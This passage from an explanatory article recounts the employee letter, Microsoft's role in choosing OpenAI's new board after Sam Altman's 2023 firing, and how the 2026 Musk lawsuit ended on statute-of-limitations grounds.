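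The directors may also have known about the Microsoft option, since Nadella told Swisher he had made clear to OpenAI over the weekend that Altman's next venture would be with Microsoft, whatever it was. The post made this public and gave hundreds of employees a specific place to go. Without the post, they might well have collected most of the same signatures for a letter, but they would have been threatening to follow Altman to a company that did not exist.

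Some employees may have signed for reasons other than devotion to Altman. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that employees had heard the situation described as a choice between Altman's return and the destruction of the company, as Entrepreneur reports, and that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Some who hesitated received pleading calls and messages from colleagues. This pressure must have grown as more people signed, because by Monday night only about two dozen employees had not.

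There is less evidence of actual retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, refused to sign, and OpenAI later fired him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, sees this as partly punishment for disloyalty. But by Aschenbrenner's own account, OpenAI told him that it would not have fired him if he had not shared a memo on poor security with the board. OpenAI cited a leak of information. Because the firing came later, it cannot show what the signatories feared in November 2023, and a fear of retaliation could have influenced them even if it was mistaken.

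Loyalty, money and fear all gave employees reason to sign, so these motives are difficult to separate. The high number of signatures is good evidence that employees wanted the crisis to end with Altman back, but weaker evidence of what they thought of the board's complaints, which most of them had never seen in detail.

### Whether the threat was a bluff

In December 2023 Business Insider reported that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft. They thought it slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Wccftech, a technology site that summarised the same report, cited a former employee who called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff. Typical equity packages were worth about $2 million over four years, and some employees doubted that Microsoft would match their pay.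 These people were speaking after they had won, when they no longer risked anything by saying that they had never meant to go.

A threat can work even if the people making it would hate to carry it out. Strikers, for example, usually want a better contract more than a strike. Whether they are bluffing depends on what they would do if the other side refused. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff seem to have preferred OpenAI under Altman to Microsoft. The letter was a bluff only if they also preferred OpenAI under the existing board to Microsoft, and Business Insider's interviews provide much less evidence about that.

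Whether an employee would leave also depended on what everyone else did. Someone content to stay at an intact OpenAI under Shear might have been unwilling to stay after the best researchers had gone and the tender offer had collapsed. A few dozen important departures could have set off hundreds more, even if almost nobody wanted to go first. The directors were therefore in serious trouble even if some of the 747 signers didn't intend to follow through.

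The board at first seemed willing to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations who spoke to the Financial Times. Directors who were fully at ease with OpenAI's destruction would have had little to fear from the letter. But Toner later described their choice as either undoing the firing or letting the company fall apart. She says others had given the staff a similar choice.

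Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told employees in a memo that "intense discussions" were continuing over "mutually acceptable options". She wrote that the talks would resume in the morning.

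## Altman's return and the later dispute over Microsoft's influence

The talks resumed on Tuesday 21 November. D'Angelo and Shear negotiated for the board. Altman had help from friends in the technology industry, including Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the staff letter had proposed as a director. Swisher (2023) reported this on X at 1:08 p.m. Pacific time. She wrote that Microsoft's people were "being kept up to speed", as Nadella wanted, but did not list the company among the negotiators.

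Altman was texting Nadella and Scott that day about who should sit on OpenAI's next board, so Microsoft was doing more than following events.

### The text thread on directors

Altman wrote that morning that he had "a positive update, ish", and later that a five-member board looked "reasonably positive". Nadella asked whether the plan was still for a board of Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, one other person "and you three". The wording suggests that Altman still hoped for a seat. Altman confirmed Summers and said the other seats were "still up in air".

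The first public version of the thread blacked out the names of people who did not get a seat. A fuller version, which GeekWire reviewed, came out when Nadella testified in May 2026. Scott's "strong strong no" was for Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran games executive, until Nadella pointed out his ties to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to both because of their links to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

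Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith, whom Nadella had added to the thread, proposed two people with experience at Netflix. Scott's longer list included the co-chair of Human Rights Watch and the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Scott also joked that he could leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, and Nadella responded with a thumbs down.

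Altman then proposed a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Under this plan, he would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing. Smith disliked the idea of Summers, whom he considered smart "but so mercurial", and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". His concern was reasonable, because D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and Taylor had been helping Altman return, which could leave Summers with the deciding vote.

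Altman wrote of the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked, "can you guys live with it?" He said he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the talks. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

The order of these last messages is unclear. GeekWire writes that the three-person plan emerged "by evening", but then describes a 2:38 p.m. message in which Altman thanked the Microsoft executives for their "partnership and trust" as coming after it. If both times are Pacific, either Altman had the plan by early afternoon or he sent his thanks before it was ready. Swisher's post slightly supports the earlier time. Just after 1 p.m., she was already predicting that Altman would return, that one of the existing directors might stay, and that the others would leave with protection from legal claims. Either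 way, Altman consulted Microsoft before OpenAI announced the new board late that night.

GeekWire calls Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". The strongest evidence is that Nadella objected to Greene and Gordon and neither joined the board. But Scott, of Microsoft, had proposed Gordon, and nothing in the thread suggests that OpenAI's directors wanted Greene. Summers is a better test, because Microsoft's president called him "too risky" and he still joined the board. Microsoft could probably have made it harder for a candidate with close ties to a competitor to join, but it did not choose the board. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the technology site The Verge, Microsoft proposed 14 names. None joined the first new board, and only Desmond-Hellmann joined later.

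### What each side gave up

OpenAI announced the settlement that night. Altman would return as chief executive, and Taylor would chair a board with Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

The directors gave way on the main issue and let Altman run OpenAI again, but in return they got some protection against his taking over. Neither he nor Brockman got a board seat, one of the directors who had fired him stayed on, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The employees got Altman back, and the tender offer went ahead, but they did not get the resignation of every director, which their letter had demanded.

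Microsoft gave up the new research group. At 10:15 p.m. it updated the blog page containing the post with statements from Altman and Nadella. Altman wrote that "with the new board and w satya's support" he was looking forward to returning to OpenAI. Nadella called the changes to the board a "first essential step" towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". He said he had agreed with Altman and Brockman that the two had "a key role to play" at OpenAI. Neither statement formally withdrew the job offer, but Altman and Brockman were no longer going to take it up.

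The word "first" mattered because the three directors were meant to appoint a larger board. Fortune, citing The Verge, reported that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the larger board, and Swisher expected Microsoft to get one or even two. Nadella has said publicly that Microsoft did not want a seat.

### The observer and the outside review

At the end of November 2023, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. The observer could attend meetings and see confidential papers but had no say in decisions. This addressed Nadella's complaint about surprises, since the board could hardly dismiss another chief executive without Microsoft hearing of it, but it gave Microsoft no power to stop a dismissal.

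Microsoft gave up its observer role in July 2024, after less than eight months. It wrote to OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities were examining the partnership by then, which gave Microsoft another reason to withdraw.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also concluded that the board had not fired him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

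The first two findings are compatible, because a board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being required to. Neither finding cleared Altman of the accusation of dishonesty, though the new directors expressed full confidence in him and returned him to the board. OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed Sutskever's memo or Murati's complaints. The New Yorker found in April 2026 that people involved disagreed about whether the new directors had received oral briefings on the details. Taylor's position was also awkward, because he oversaw the review after helping Altman in the talks.

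Desmond-Hellmann, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, joined the board with Altman. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann four months earlier. Her appointment is the clearest overlap between Microsoft's preferences and the eventual board, but it doesn't show that the directors chose her because he had suggested her. She had run one of the world's largest charities and would have been an obvious candidate for a nonprofit's board.

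D'Angelo was still a director during the 2026 trial. Summers had resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

### What competition authorities concluded

Within weeks of Altman's return, regulators began examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Merger authorities can investigate when one company gains control of another, even without buying a majority stake, because this is in effect a merger.

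The European Commission first examined the partnership under that test. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

British law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy from the stronger "de facto control", and a move from the first to the second can count as a new merger. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its 2019 investment. It also considered whether later events, including Altman's reinstatement, had given Microsoft de facto control, and concluded that they had not, so it had no merger to review. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report of January 2025 did not decide who controlled OpenAI.

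These findings help Microsoft, but they address a narrower question than the one Musk later raised. The CMA was deciding whether it had the power to review a merger. Musk's question was whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray a charity, which a company could in principle do with influence alone.

### The argument at trial

Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024 and added Microsoft several months later, according to a news report republished by Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). By the time of the trial he had three main claims. The first was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit had breached a charitable trust by using his donations for something other than their charitable purpose. The second was that they and OpenAI's business had unjustly enriched themselves, and the third was that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust. Musk sought Altman's removal from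 the board, the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a more conventional for-profit company, and damages that reporters put at $134 billion or $150 billion.

Musk's lawyers argued that the text thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit board despite having no formal role in its governance. Steven Molo asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors came from a safety background. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He said OpenAI needed directors with "the right sort of maturity" so that it did not "blow up".

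WilmerHale's finding that the firing did not arise from product safety concerns supports Nadella's account of what had gone wrong. It does less to answer Molo's question, which was about the people who would oversee the nonprofit from then on. Their duty was to make sure that AGI benefited humanity. Nadella was judging candidates mainly by whether they would keep OpenAI steady and whether they had ties to Microsoft's competitors, which are normal concerns for an investor but different from that duty.

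Nadella's main defence at the trial, GeekWire reported, was that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The thread supports his account of who started the discussion, and the appointment of Summers shows that OpenAI could go against Microsoft's advice. But when Altman asked, the board had already fired him, and he was consulting his prospective employer about the directors who would replace it. The board was legally free to ignore Nadella, yet it had to reach a settlement while Microsoft was offering jobs to nearly all of OpenAI's staff.

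Nadella also said that nobody had given him a specific reason for the firing beyond the public statement about candour. He told the jury that he could not get clear answers from board members and that there may have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News. Molo suggested that the public statement was enough of an explanation. Lopatto disagreed, recalling that people had speculated widely about what it meant. She also thought it "weird" to treat Nadella as having acted improperly by trying to steady a collapsing partner.

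Molo had stronger evidence on Microsoft's interests. He showed the jury a January 2023 memo from Smith to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the investment could just as easily have become worthless. He also acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the OpenAI nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants or research it had produced. This made it harder for Microsoft to claim that it had followed the charity's work closely, though Nadella argued that the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world.

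Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, said in a deposition that the company had "zero voting rights". However, he also testified that its approval rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Altman answered at the trial that the old board itself had rehired him. This is procedurally correct, because only the existing directors could reinstate him and appoint their successors. But he had described the same events differently in March 2024 on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that in practice it had not worked, which was "its own kind of governance failure". Both statements can be true, because the directors chose to rehire him after finding that they could not enforce their decision to fire him.

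In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer Molo also returned to the firing as a sign that even OpenAI's own board had not trusted Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But the firing complicates the claim about Microsoft. Directors who fired Altman without consulting their largest investor were plainly not under its control on 17 November, so Musk's lawyers needed the jury to believe that Microsoft's power over the board became decisive over the next four days.

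### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide that question.

According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors answered "yes" on the verdict form when asked whether the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, barred the claim for breach of charitable trust, and they gave the same answer for unjust enrichment. Under the form's instructions, they were then to skip the remaining questions, including those about whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach.

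Musk had three years to sue on the first claim and two on the second, according to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. OpenAI argued that any harm he complained of had happened before then. The American Bazaar lists a third date, 14 November 2021, for the claim against Microsoft, but the jurors did not reach it. All three dates fall well before Altman's firing, so the jury could accept OpenAI's defence without forming a view of the post, the job offer or the texts about directors.

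Some reports said that the jury had found OpenAI and its founders "not liable", which was accurate about the result, but the jurors made no finding that the defendants had behaved properly. Their verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, 2026).

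Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had already suggested an appeal would be difficult to win. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, and when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to further proceedings on claims the jury had not examined. By early December 2026, there was no reliable report that he had filed the appeal, and no court was known to have ruled on whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI's board.
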